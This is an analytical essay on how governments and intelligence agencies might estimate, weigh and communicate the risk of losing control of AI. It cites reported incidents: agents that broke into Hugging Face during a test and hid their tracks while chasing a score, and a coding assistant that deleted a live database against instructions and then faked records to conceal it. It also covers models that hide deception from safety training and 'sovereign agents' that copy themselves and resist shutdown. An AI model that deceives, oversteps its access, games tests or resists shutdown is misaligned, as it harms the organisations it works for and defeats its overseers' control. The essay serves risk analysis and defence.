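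This quantum computer is a good comparison for loss of control, since both are future dangers without a date. ODNI clearly explained how the quantum computer would cause harm, but on loss of control it only reminded readers that humans should stay in charge. Perhaps the agencies think loss of control is less likely. Quantum computing may also be easier to write about, because experts broadly agree on what the machine would do and defenders already have a plan. We can't tell from the published text which explanation is right.

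### What ODNI's silence can prove

ODNI's 2026 assessment also omits disinformation, as Defense One notes. The Department of Homeland Security had listed AI-generated disinformation among its concerns less than 18 months earlier, and McCallum says that AI can already produce propaganda tailored to the individual, so American analysts almost certainly knew of the problem. They may have decided that it mattered less, or the administration's priorities may have influenced what went into the public version. Either could also explain why ODNI wrote so little about loss of control.

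Silence is still weak evidence of a lack of concern, and a rough calculation shows how weak. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the agencies privately regard loss of control as a serious long-term danger. If they do, there might be a 70% chance that they would still leave it out of a public assessment focused on the next year. If they don't, the chance that they would leave it out might be 95%. After reading an assessment that leaves it out, the outsider should put the chance that the agencies are seriously concerned at

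(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 42%

These figures are invented. Someone who thinks the agencies would be quick to publish such a concern will get a bigger drop. If the 70% were 20%, the answer would be about 17%, so Klippenstein's argument depends heavily on how open he thinks the agencies are. The calculation also covers only what the agencies believe, and they could be overestimating or underestimating the danger from AI.

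## Can an agency tell how likely loss of control is?

An agency could make a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI agents will break into another company's computers in the next year, because they did so several times in 2026. It has no comparable basis for estimating the chance of loss of control, because no case is on record. It can still work out how loss of control might happen and what signs it would see beforehand. Many people, including dozens of current and former American officials, give percentages, but their estimates differ too much to treat the average as a finding.

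### Why the usual methods fit badly

MI5 can learn of a terrorist plot from an informant or an intercepted message, because plotters need to talk to each other and usually plan well before they act. An AI system may have no harmful plan until it is partway through a task, and might then act within minutes. The nearest equivalent to an intercepted message is the reasoning that many models write out as they work, which their developers can read. This is valuable but not fully reliable. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, cites experiments in which models concealed their reasoning or changed their behaviour when they detected a test.

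Analysts also have no past cases of loss of control to count, so they have to compare AI with something else. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where complex systems behaved in ways their operators couldn't correct in time. That comparison makes some failures of AI look likely. But an AI system might copy itself to other computers, and nothing similar happens in an aircraft crash, so these accidents provide little evidence about whether people could recover from a failure of AI. Someone who compares AI with earlier technologies that people wrongly expected to end the world will get an estimate close to zero. The estimate depends largely on the comparison, and analysts have no good way to tell which comparison is right.

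The companies that make the models hold much of the best evidence: test results, records of what their agents did, and unreleased systems. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), American intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release under a voluntary partnership with developers. These checks could also come too late, because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that national security specialists in a survey IST published in September 2026 worried that the US government cannot verify leading developers' claims.

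Even the developer may not know what has happened. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. An intelligence agency that relied on OpenAI for information would have learned of the attack's origin at least a week after it ended.

### What capability, intent and opportunity could mean for AI

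Capability is the easiest of the three to test. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to do much better before people could lose control of it: plan by itself over long periods, hide its actions, evade oversight, get access to real-world systems and resist attempts to shut it down. Testers can set tasks for each of these, but the results may mislead if they test one copy of a model at a time, because hundreds of copies working together may do something that none could do alone.

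Analysts can use propensity in place of intent. Propensity is how often a system takes a harmful action that nobody asked for when it has the chance. Testers can count such actions, but they struggle to detect rare ones. If one run in a million led to a serious escape attempt, 10 million runs would produce about ten attempts, and customers run popular models far more often than that. But by the statistical rule used for the Canadian forecasts, 1,000 test runs without an attempt would only rule out rates above about 3 in 1,000, which is 3,000 times the rate in this example.

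*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends paying more attention to opportunity, especially where people deploy a system, which tools it can use and which permissions it has. This seems sensible for an intelligence agency, because it can find out whether a bank's AI agents can move money without approval, even if nobody understands how the model works.

Multiplying the three factors together is a problem because they affect each other. An AI system that gets better at finding flaws in software can get into computers that people meant to keep closed to it, so its capability creates some of its opportunity, whereas becoming a better chemist doesn't get a terrorist into a locked laboratory.

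### High-impact/low-probability analysis

The US government's tradecraft primer, a 2009 handbook on methods of analysis, describes a technique for events that seem unlikely but would matter a great deal. Analysts set aside how likely the event is and work out how it could happen. They define the outcome, find plausible paths to it, name events that could trigger each path, list indicators that the path has begun, and identify what would prevent the outcome. The technique doesn't produce a probability, but it can help analysts notice that they dismissed something too quickly, and collectors can look for the indicators.

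An agency must first define "loss of control", which is hard because people use the term for very different things. Apollo Research, where Stix and colleagues work, says policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of it. Stix and colleagues grade cases by severity and duration. The lowest grade is a deviation, in which a system does something unwanted but causes limited harm. The next is "bounded" loss of control, which people could still end, and the highest is "strict" loss of control, which they could not.

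Analysts could forecast whether, by the end of 2031, an AI system will have acted against its operators' instructions for at least 30 days, despite a government's efforts to stop it, and caused deaths or serious damage to essential services. The exact figures are arbitrary, but analysts could check the forecast against what happens. This definition leaves out gradual loss of control through delegation, which analysts should assess separately because it would develop over years, perhaps without anyone ever trying to stop the system.

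The next step is to identify how loss of control could happen. Digi24, a Romanian news site, describes a report by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Hayum is concerned about "sovereign agents", which could obtain computing power, copy themselves across networks and resist shutdown. He thinks an agent could become sovereign because someone tells it to survive. It could also become sovereign without anyone wanting it to, because its task is so long or difficult that it never ends, or because it concludes that staying in operation is the best way to complete its mission.

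The table works through three paths to the outcome defined above.

| Path | Possible trigger | Indicators | What could avert it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its developer's computers during a task and keeps running elsewhere | A test that has internet access by mistake | Unexplained network connections; requests for extra permissions; copies of the model on outside machines | Tighter permissions; constant monitoring; prompt reports of incidents |
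| Someone releases an agent with instructions to survive | A highly capable model that anyone can download | Agents that rent computers and copy themselves with no identifiable customer | Identity checks by hosting and payment companies; limits on releasing such models |
| A system that helps to develop AI weakens the controls on its successor | A developer cuts back human review to keep up with a rival | Unrecorded changes to a model; behaviour that reappears after safety training | Independent review of the code and training; checks by a different model |

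An agency would need different sources for each path. Developers could report most of the indicators for the first and third paths, but a criminal investigator or a hosting company might notice the second before anyone else does. Hayum recommends, among other measures, stronger identity checks, cybersecurity and payment systems. These would help most on the second path because the developer may no longer control the model.

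A good indicator appears when the outcome is approaching and seldom appears otherwise. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapted the methods agencies use to warn of missile launches and troop movements, and proposed seven indicators for loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and acquiring resources without permission. They found that all seven had appeared in experiments or in real use by February 2026. In one case from 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything, then created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the deletion. People recovered from cases like this, so seeing one of the seven indicators again is weak evidence that control is about to fail.

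Analysts would therefore have to track how frequent and how serious the behaviour is. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, but the July attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on it. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research and controlled tests, and the attack began in such a test. Level 4 includes strategic concealment and measurable harm, which the attack also seems to have involved. An agency using the scale would first have to decide how to rate behaviour that starts in a test and then affects systems outside it.

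It is also unclear whether there would be much warning. IST's survey respondents split evenly on whether reliable signs would come before AI that matches people in every field, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical.

One weakness of the technique is that a detailed story tends to sound more likely than a vague one. Each detail that analysts add to a path makes it easier to imagine but less likely to happen.

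### The case that it is unlikely

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) provides some of the best arguments on this side. The study, which Klippenstein cites, covers nuclear war, engineered pathogens and geo-engineering (deliberate changes to the climate). The researchers concluded that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to bring about. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they considered pandemics a bigger threat than the other two.

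Michael Vermeer, the lead researcher, sets out the argument for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Extinction would be physically hard to cause because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. Even a full nuclear exchange would probably leave survivors, a pathogen would have to reach isolated communities, and heating the planet enough would take industrial quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. An AI system would also have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and then keep running with nobody left to maintain its machines.

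Similar obstacles apply to the less extreme outcome defined above. The most capable models need large numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so an escaped copy would have to find computers to run on and a way to pay for them. The owners of those computers could notice it and switch it off. Its developer would know its weaknesses better than anyone and could use other copies of the same model to hunt for it. A smaller model could hide more easily but would probably be less able to resist a government.

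According to Axios, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large group of experts and backed by many governments, found that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable takeover. TVW quotes him as saying that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will filter so much of the information people receive.

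These arguments support calling the outcome unlikely in the next year or two. For it to happen, the AI system would have to succeed many times in a row while the people opposing it kept failing. So far, people have regained control after each publicly reported incident.

### The case against confidence in that judgement

RAND's conclusion is only about extinction, so it excludes even a nuclear war that killed most of humanity. According to The Sociable, RAND thinks AI could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to do so and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. An AI's need to survive without people is the operational obstacle that matters least for loss of control, since a system could escape human control while people still ran the power stations it needed.

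The obstacles are also less independent than they look. Suppose there are five, and an AI system has a 20% chance of overcoming each. If they are independent, its chance of overcoming all five is

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%

But the main uncertainty is how capable AI will become, and greater capability helps with every obstacle at once. Say there is a 10% chance that AI becomes good enough to overcome each obstacle 80% of the time, and that otherwise it succeeds about 13% of the time. The average for each obstacle is still 20%, but the chance of overcoming all five is now

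0.1 × 0.8⁵ + 0.9 × 0.13⁵ ≈ 3.3%

That is about 100 times as high. The figures are invented, but the error is easy to make, and a long list of obstacles can leave an analyst far too confident.

Judgements about present systems also go out of date quickly. The International AI Safety Report was five months old when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents showed some ability to get into outside systems and to hide their actions, both of which are on Axios's list. The attack doesn't contradict the report, because humanity did not lose control.

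Good behaviour in tests is less reassuring for an AI model than for an ordinary machine. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to deceive. The models kept the behaviour through later safety training, and in some cases that training taught them to hide it better. The experiments show that developers could miss deception if it arose by accident, but not how often it would arise, because the researchers planted it themselves.

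Some specialists go much further. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, told TVW that nobody knows how to build it safely and that building it with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neither they nor LeCun can point to a past case. The disagreement is largely about whether AI's abilities will grow faster than people's means of controlling it, and there is too little evidence to justify much confidence either way.

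### What the 2026 incidents add

In the July attack, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that the agents appeared to conspire to hide their tracks. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Digi24 reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have also disclosed that their agents got past restrictions in security tests and attacked real organisations.

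The AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, or attempts at a task. If each action came from a different run, about 16% of the runs included one. This rate measures propensity, and it is more useful than a single dramatic story because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. But it applies only to the models and tasks tested, and an unsanctioned action can be anything from a trivial breach of the rules to a serious attack.

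These incidents confirm several assumptions in the paths above. Agents can cooperate on something nobody told them to do, conceal it, and reach real computers from what their developers thought was a closed test, all in pursuit of an ordinary goal such as a good score. An analyst who had considered any of these steps far-fetched should now think the first path more likely.

This summer's incidents still fall well short of loss of control. The agents did not keep running for weeks on computers that OpenAI couldn't reach, and nobody has reported that they blocked an attempt to shut them down. Hayum calls these agents "persistent", because they went too far in pursuing a task, and reserves "sovereign" for agents that secure their own survival. An agent that breaks into a company to get a better score may have no reason to keep running once the test is over.

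The number of reported incidents is also a poor guide to the trend. Developers ran more agents in 2026 than before and looked harder for bad behaviour after July, so reports could rise even if each agent were becoming safer. An agency would need to know the total number of runs, which only the developers have.

### The survey of officials

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports IST's survey of 111 American specialists. Of those who estimated the probability that AI "operates outside human control within ten years", 87% put it at 10% or higher, and the median estimate was 33%. On the British yardstick, 33% counts as "unlikely" and 10% as "highly unlikely".

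About 87% of the respondents were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service, and they included retired generals and former senior officials. But only about a fifth of those with government experience had worked in an intelligence agency, and all the respondents answered as individuals. Their answers are therefore not an intelligence assessment, although many respondents have written or read such assessments.

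IST recruited people through its professional networks and then asked them to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 to everyone who completed the survey. The survey report acknowledges that this method probably attracted people who already thought AI was an important policy issue. If all 111 respondents answered the question on control, the 87% amounts to about 97 people, or 28% of those IST invited. Nobody knows how the people who didn't respond would have answered. According to the foreword, IST chose a sample size that would avoid too much bias in either direction, but a larger sample doesn't correct bias caused by how people were recruited.

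The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and was IST's partner in the project. The institute has an interest in a worrying result, because it organised a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. However, two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in collecting forecasts, and the published report openly discusses its limitations.

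The question's wording is a bigger problem than the survey's sponsor. "Operates outside human control" could describe a permanent takeover or an agent that attacks a company for three days before someone stops it. On the second reading, the event had arguably already happened when the survey closed on 15 July, so even an answer of 75% was too low. The middle half of respondents ranged from 15% to 75%, with clusters towards both ends, so the median of 33% doesn't represent a common view.

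Other answers suggest that many respondents had something less than a catastrophe in mind. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, although that question covered a period more than twice as long as the one about losing control. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. A headline saying that officials expect a one in three chance of losing control of AI would give most readers a much darker impression than these figures justify.

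Small changes in wording can also make people's estimates inconsistent. Scher told TVW that AI researchers in a survey by AI Impacts, a research group, gave a median chance of around 10% that AI "kills us all". That question asked how likely it was that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Other researchers in the survey answered a broader question, about AI causing that outcome in any way, and their median was 5%. The broader event cannot be less likely than the narrower one, so even experts' estimates should be treated with caution.

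In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that the recent incidents all happened after the survey closed and would have influenced the results. The attack on Hugging Face happened a few days before the survey closed but became public only afterwards, so she is probably right that it would have influenced the answers had people known about it. These specialists might now give higher answers.

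The survey's median of 33% is compatible with the International AI Safety Report's finding that AI was not capable of causing humanity to lose control, because the report described the systems of early 2026, while the survey respondents were forecasting ten years of further development. IST could make a future comparison much more informative by asking the same people again about a precisely defined outcome, with separate questions for one year and ten years. If their one-year answers rose sharply after the July attack, that would suggest they now doubt the developers' existing controls, and not only the developers' ability to control the more powerful systems of the 2030s.

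## How should a government weigh an unlikely but severe outcome?

A government has to decide how much to spend on a danger even when its advisers can't agree on how likely it is. One common approach is to estimate the expected loss, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. This is an average over many imagined years, so an event that will probably never occur can have an expected loss of 1,000 deaths a year.

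### One label for three very different dangers

Take an invented event that would kill one million people. If it has a 1 in 20 chance of happening in any year, the expected loss is

1,000,000 × 1/20 = 50,000 deaths a year

Suppose an event would kill a million people. If its probability is 1 in 20 a year, the expected loss is 50,000 deaths a year. At 1 in 1,000 it is 1,000 deaths, and at 1 in 100,000 it is 10. A British analyst could correctly call all three probabilities "a remote chance". About 1,600 people die on Britain's roads each year, so at 1 in 20 the danger would deserve to be among a government's highest priorities, but at 1 in 100,000 it would be hard to justify funding it ahead of safer road junctions.

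The period matters as much as the label. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in ten years is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

This assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, which is doubtful for a danger that grows as AI improves. If the chance started at 1% and doubled every two years, the chance of the event happening within ten years would be about 48%. An agency that looked only one year ahead could truthfully report a remote chance at the start of the decade, even though the event was about as likely as not to happen by the end of it.

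### How the National Risk Register scores a danger

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July. It covers 95 risks, including eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Officials score each risk from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood. The impact score is based on the risk's most severe consequences for such things as human welfare, essential services and the economy. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, 2 means 0.2–1%, 3 means 1–5%, 4 means 5–25% and 5 means more than 25%.

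Both scores apply to a reasonable worst case, the worst plausible version of the risk after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, officials assume that up to half the population falls ill. They give this scenario the top score for impact and a likelihood of 5–25%. According to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, using the same kind of scenario for every risk stops officials from comparing the best case for one with the worst case for another.

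Likelihood here means the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the assessment period, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* explained for the 2023 edition. The period is now two years for attacks and other malicious acts, because such threats can change quickly, and five years for everything else. An event with the same yearly chance can therefore score higher when it is assessed over five years than over two, as the invented event shows.

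| Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year | Score as an attack (two years) | Score as an accident (five years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 50,000 | 4 (9.8%) | 4 (22.6%) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 (just under 0.2%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 (0.002%) | 1 (0.005%) |

The register does better than the probability yardstick because it separates a 1 in 20 chance of an attack from chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. But it gives those two smaller chances the same score, although the expected loss is 100 times as large at 1 in 1,000. It could also make an accidental release of a pathogen look more likely than a deliberate one when their yearly chances are equal.

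Planners can also go wrong by focusing on a single worst case. The Covid inquiry's first report, in 2024, found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic because officials had concentrated on influenza. If officials exclude highly unlikely extremes, they may also exclude the AI outcomes that worry people most.

The government classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, rather than including it in the guide's list of the most significant risks. Chronic risks are continuous problems that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. Officials assess them by a different method in a separate document, the Chronic Risks Analysis, so AI itself has no score comparable to those for floods and pandemics. Whoever is responsible for an acute risk, meaning a sudden emergency, must show how AI and other chronic risks could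 make it worse. The guide gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch.

This arrangement works reasonably well for weapons. CBRN attacks are on the list of most significant risks, and officials can raise their likelihood scores if AI makes attacks easier, though the public can't tell how much of a score is due to AI. The arrangement also suits a gradual loss of control through delegation, but not a sudden one, which would be an acute emergency. The government may have assessed a sudden loss of control in secret, since it leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the register.

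### Rules for deciding

A government can use expected loss to decide how much to spend on the dangers that a register only ranks. Suppose a programme costing £500 million a year would halve the chance of the invented event, and the government will pay up to £2 million to prevent one death, roughly the figure British transport planners use. At a yearly chance of 1 in 20, the programme would save 25,000 lives a year on average, worth £50 billion. At 1 in 1,000, it would save 500, worth £1 billion, and would still be good value. At 1 in 100,000, it would save five, worth £10 million, so the money would do far more good elsewhere.

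The best argument for expected loss is that it gives a life the same value whether a car crash or a pandemic threatens it. The main objection is that the calculation needs a probability, and nobody has a well-founded one for loss of control. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, so is the expected loss. The rule also treats one disaster that kills a million people as no worse than a million accidents that kill one person each, though the disaster might destroy institutions that the survivors need.

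The precautionary principle allows a government to act against a threat without knowing how likely it is. In the version that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The best argument for this is that conclusive evidence may arrive too late, especially if the danger is an AI system that could copy itself beyond anyone's reach. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. Slowing down AI to prevent an engineered pandemic could delay a vaccine against a natural one. The Rio version partly avoids this objection by requiring measures to be cost-effective, but cost-effectiveness is hard to judge without some idea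 of the probability.

The "one percent doctrine" is a much more extreme rule. In his 2006 book of that name, the journalist Ron Suskind reports that Dick Cheney, then US vice president, set it out in November 2001 while discussing the possibility that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. If there was a 1% chance of this, Cheney said, the government had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response".

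Under the doctrine, a 1% chance and a 90% chance get the same response. Its best defence is that analysts can't reliably tell 1% from 5%, and that a nuclear attack on a city would be terrible enough to justify a great effort in either case. But a government that faced 100 separate threats, each with a 1% chance of being real, would treat all of them as certain when on average only one was real, and some of its responses would do harm.

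Expected loss shows when the doctrine gives the right answer. Suppose a response costs C and would certainly prevent a harm of size L, which has a probability p. The response is worthwhile if

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If the harm would be 100 times as bad as the response that would prevent it, the response is worthwhile when the probability of the harm is above 1%, which is Cheney's figure. If the harm would be only twice as bad, the probability has to be above 50%. A 1% chance can therefore justify questioning a scientist or guarding a laboratory, but it will seldom justify a war.

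Governments can rely less on probabilities if they choose measures that are useful in many scenarios. The UK government already prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services, and it maintains stockpiles and expert response teams. This approach suits biological threats especially well. Disease surveillance and the capacity to make vaccines quickly would help whether a pathogen came from nature, a laboratory accident or a terrorist who used AI, so the government can fund them without first settling how much AI helps terrorists. The main objection is that general measures can miss problems specific to one threat. For example, backup generators would keep a hospital running while an AI system attacked the power grid, but they wouldn't help anyone shut down the AI system.

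Another option is to pay for better information, which is most valuable when it could change the decision. Suppose officials think the yearly chance of the invented event is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The £500 million programme would save 252.5 lives a year on average, worth £505 million, so it is barely worth buying. Its net benefit is £5 million. If a study could reveal the true chance, the government would buy the programme only if the answer was 1 in 1,000, and the average net benefit would be

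0.5 × (£1,000 million − £500 million) = £250 million a year

The study would therefore be worth up to £245 million for each year it guided the decision. Real studies are never so conclusive, but one a tenth as useful would still justify a lot of laboratory research. The main objection is that governments often commission research to avoid a decision, and the harm may occur before the results are ready. Research also cannot answer some questions, such as the yearly chance of an event that has never happened.

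### The failures of 2001 and 2002

In 2001, before the attacks of 11 September, the United States did too little about a real threat, and people who want more action on AI tend to cite that failure. People who want less action tend to cite Iraq. US intelligence agencies overstated the threat from Iraq in 2002, and the government went to war over it in 2003.

The 9/11 Commission reported in July 2004 that the most important failure was one of imagination, because leaders had not understood how grave the threat was. But officials also failed to use specific information they had. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* (2026) recalls some of the commission's findings. On four occasions in 2001, the CIA, the FBI or both could have resumed the search for two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. An FBI agent in Arizona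 had written to headquarters that he suspected al-Qaeda members were training at flight schools there. The president's daily intelligence brief of 6 August had warned that Osama bin Laden was determined to attack inside the United States.

Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission, later said that most of its members felt the attack would have been prevented if the agencies had been talking to each other. He may be right, though the clues are easier to pick out now than in the summer of 2001, when officials were also receiving many reports that led nowhere.

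The October 2002 estimate on Iraq had the opposite fault. The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and they expressed high confidence that its weapons programmes were continuing. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in July 2004 that most of the estimate's major judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

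The Silberman–Robb commission found that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by assuming that Iraq had the weapons and looking for evidence that it did not. When they found little sign of weapons, they took this as evidence that Iraq was hiding them well. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested on one defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made up his story. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear judgement, and specialists at the Department of Energy doubted a key piece of evidence for it, but neither changed the main conclusion. Britain had made similar mistakes. After an official review under Lord Butler in 2004, the government created the standards office now known as PHIA.

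The two failures are connected, because by 2002 analysts had good reason to fear another underestimate. They had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf war and had not prevented the attacks of 2001. The Silberman–Robb commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgements, but it described a climate that did not encourage scepticism.

Governments should require stronger evidence for more drastic measures, rather than aim for a level of alarm between those of 2001 and 2002. Putting two men on a watchlist and checking some flight schools might have stopped the hijackers. These measures required little money or effort, so they would have been worthwhile even if the chance of a plot was very small. The invasion of Iraq was enormously expensive and impossible to reverse, and it led to the deaths of well over 100,000 Iraqis. By the formula above,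 only a very high probability could have justified it, and the intelligence couldn't support one. (The US government had other motives for the war as well, so a better estimate might not have prevented it.) For AI, a weak warning can justify asking a developer for its test results, but banning a whole class of models needs better evidence.

### The House committee's warning and the charge of threat inflation

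The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence applied the lesson of 2001 to AI in its review of the 9/11 Commission's work, released on 31 August 2026. The review was written by politicians of both parties who oversee the agencies, so it is not an intelligence assessment. The committee warned that the country risked forgetting its earlier failure of imagination, and said the country should keep its capacity to "imagine and prepare for the worst".

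It quoted testimony from Benjamin Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, who said that AI presents a similar challenge, that the technology is advancing faster than institutions are adapting, and that private companies hold the most important information. The comparison with 2001 is useful, although the CIA and FBI at least belonged to the same government, while AI developers are outside it.

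One of the committee's 20 recommendations is to address "Black Swan" risks from AI. The committee thinks frontier models could make it significantly easier for terrorists and other rogue actors to carry out more destructive attacks. It gives the example of building a bioweapon, and says developers' attempts to stop models from giving such help are unlikely to fully succeed. It gives no probability, and the recommendation covers misuse, not loss of control. The label is slightly odd, because the writer Nassim Taleb popularised "black swan" as a term for an extreme event that almost nobody expects, and officials have been warning about this one since 2023.

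The committee's advice is much vaguer than its warning. It asks the agencies and policymakers to "carefully consider" how to keep AI tools away from rogue actors, and says the agencies should adopt advanced AI faster, with testing and human oversight. Gizmodo mocks this advice, asking what specific measure could prevent an AI disaster. Its criticism of the advice is fair, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

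Threat inflation, or presenting a danger as greater than the evidence warrants, is a more serious charge. Critics can object that there is no limit to the disasters people can imagine, and that nobody can disprove a claim that officials have failed to imagine enough. Money spent on imagined threats also cannot be spent on real ones. John Mueller and Mark Stewart made this argument about terrorism in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They calculated that the increase in American spending on homeland security after 2001 would have been worthwhile only if it had prevented more than four attacks a day, each on the scale of the failed car bombing in Times Square in 2010. Their result depends on the size of the attack, however, and far fewer successes would justify the spending if one of them prevented a biological attack that would have killed a million people.

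The committee's own account partly supports the critics. The House Intelligence Committee's *House Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan 9/11 Commission Review Report* (2026) describes nearly 20 years of "understandable myopia on counterterrorism", during which the country neglected hostile states. So the reaction to one failure of imagination contributed to the neglect of other threats. In discussing sabotage and other covert pressure by foreign governments, the committee also recommends an approach that "lowers the bar on evidentiary proof" of their plans or intentions. That recommendation is not about AI, but it carries a known danger, because in 2002 analysts accepted weak evidence about a hostile government's weapons, with disastrous results. The committee recognises this danger elsewhere in the review, citing past pressure to link Saddam Hussein's regime with al-Qaeda and urging agencies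 to guard against groupthink.

On balance, the committee did not inflate the threat when it wrote that AI models could make attacks easier, and the published research on uplift is compatible with that claim. The comparison with September 2001 goes further than the evidence, because the agencies then had reports about particular men preparing an attack, and no agency has published anything comparable about an AI-assisted biological plot. The comparison supports inexpensive steps to find out more, but not treating such an attack as imminent.

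### What governments have done: the October 2026 guidance

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA), and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on what developers should do when AI agents misbehave during training and testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the guidance contains ten voluntary practices. It covers cases in which agents undermine the operator's rules or safeguards without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July.

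The practices follow five stages, which *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes in more detail. To prepare, a developer lists its computer systems and their risks, builds several layers of protection and gives agents only the access they need. To detect trouble, it monitors the agents' behaviour constantly. When an incident occurs, it isolates the affected systems, cancels passwords and other credentials the agents could use, works out how far the damage extends and looks for the underlying cause. Before agents resume work, the developer confirms that it has contained the problem and records any remaining risks. Finally, it informs everyone affected, reports to government where required, and tells the public where appropriate.

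iXBT notes that none of these methods is new, since the guidance collects existing practices into one checklist. This is a strength if the aim is to find measures that are useful in many scenarios. Limiting an agent's access also limits the damage from a human hacker or an ordinary software fault. A developer can justify most of the list without believing that a catastrophic loss of control is at all likely, because smaller incidents have already happened several times.

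The guidance also covers only training and testing. It does little about a model that someone has downloaded and released with instructions to survive, and it is not designed to stop people from using AI to make weapons. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. A plan that relies on an engineer to read an alert and decide what to do may therefore be too slow. NIST intends to revise its main guidance on responding to computer incidents and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions by AI.

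The reporting stage could be the most valuable, because the agencies need to know how often agents escape their limits and how serious each case is. The guidance recommends reporting incidents as early as possible and publishing lessons that would help other developers. But reporting an embarrassing incident mostly hurts the company that reports it, while much of the benefit goes to competitors and the public, so voluntary reporting will probably miss some of the incidents that agencies most need to know about.

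## How are these findings told to the public without alarm?

An agency that wants to warn people about AI without frightening them needs to tell them what has happened, what might happen and what they can do. In his speeches, McCallum has described the first two carefully but has given the public little advice about AI. Research on warnings suggests that people respond better when a warning comes with advice, and that officials can admit uncertainty without losing much trust.

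### How McCallum words his warnings

After warning about autonomous AI in 2025, McCallum acknowledged "the risk of hype and scare-mongering" and promised to choose his words carefully. He said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" and called himself, on the whole, a tech optimist. A year later, according to Khanna, he said that his "adrenaline thresholds are set pretty high" and that MI5 is not easy to alarm either.

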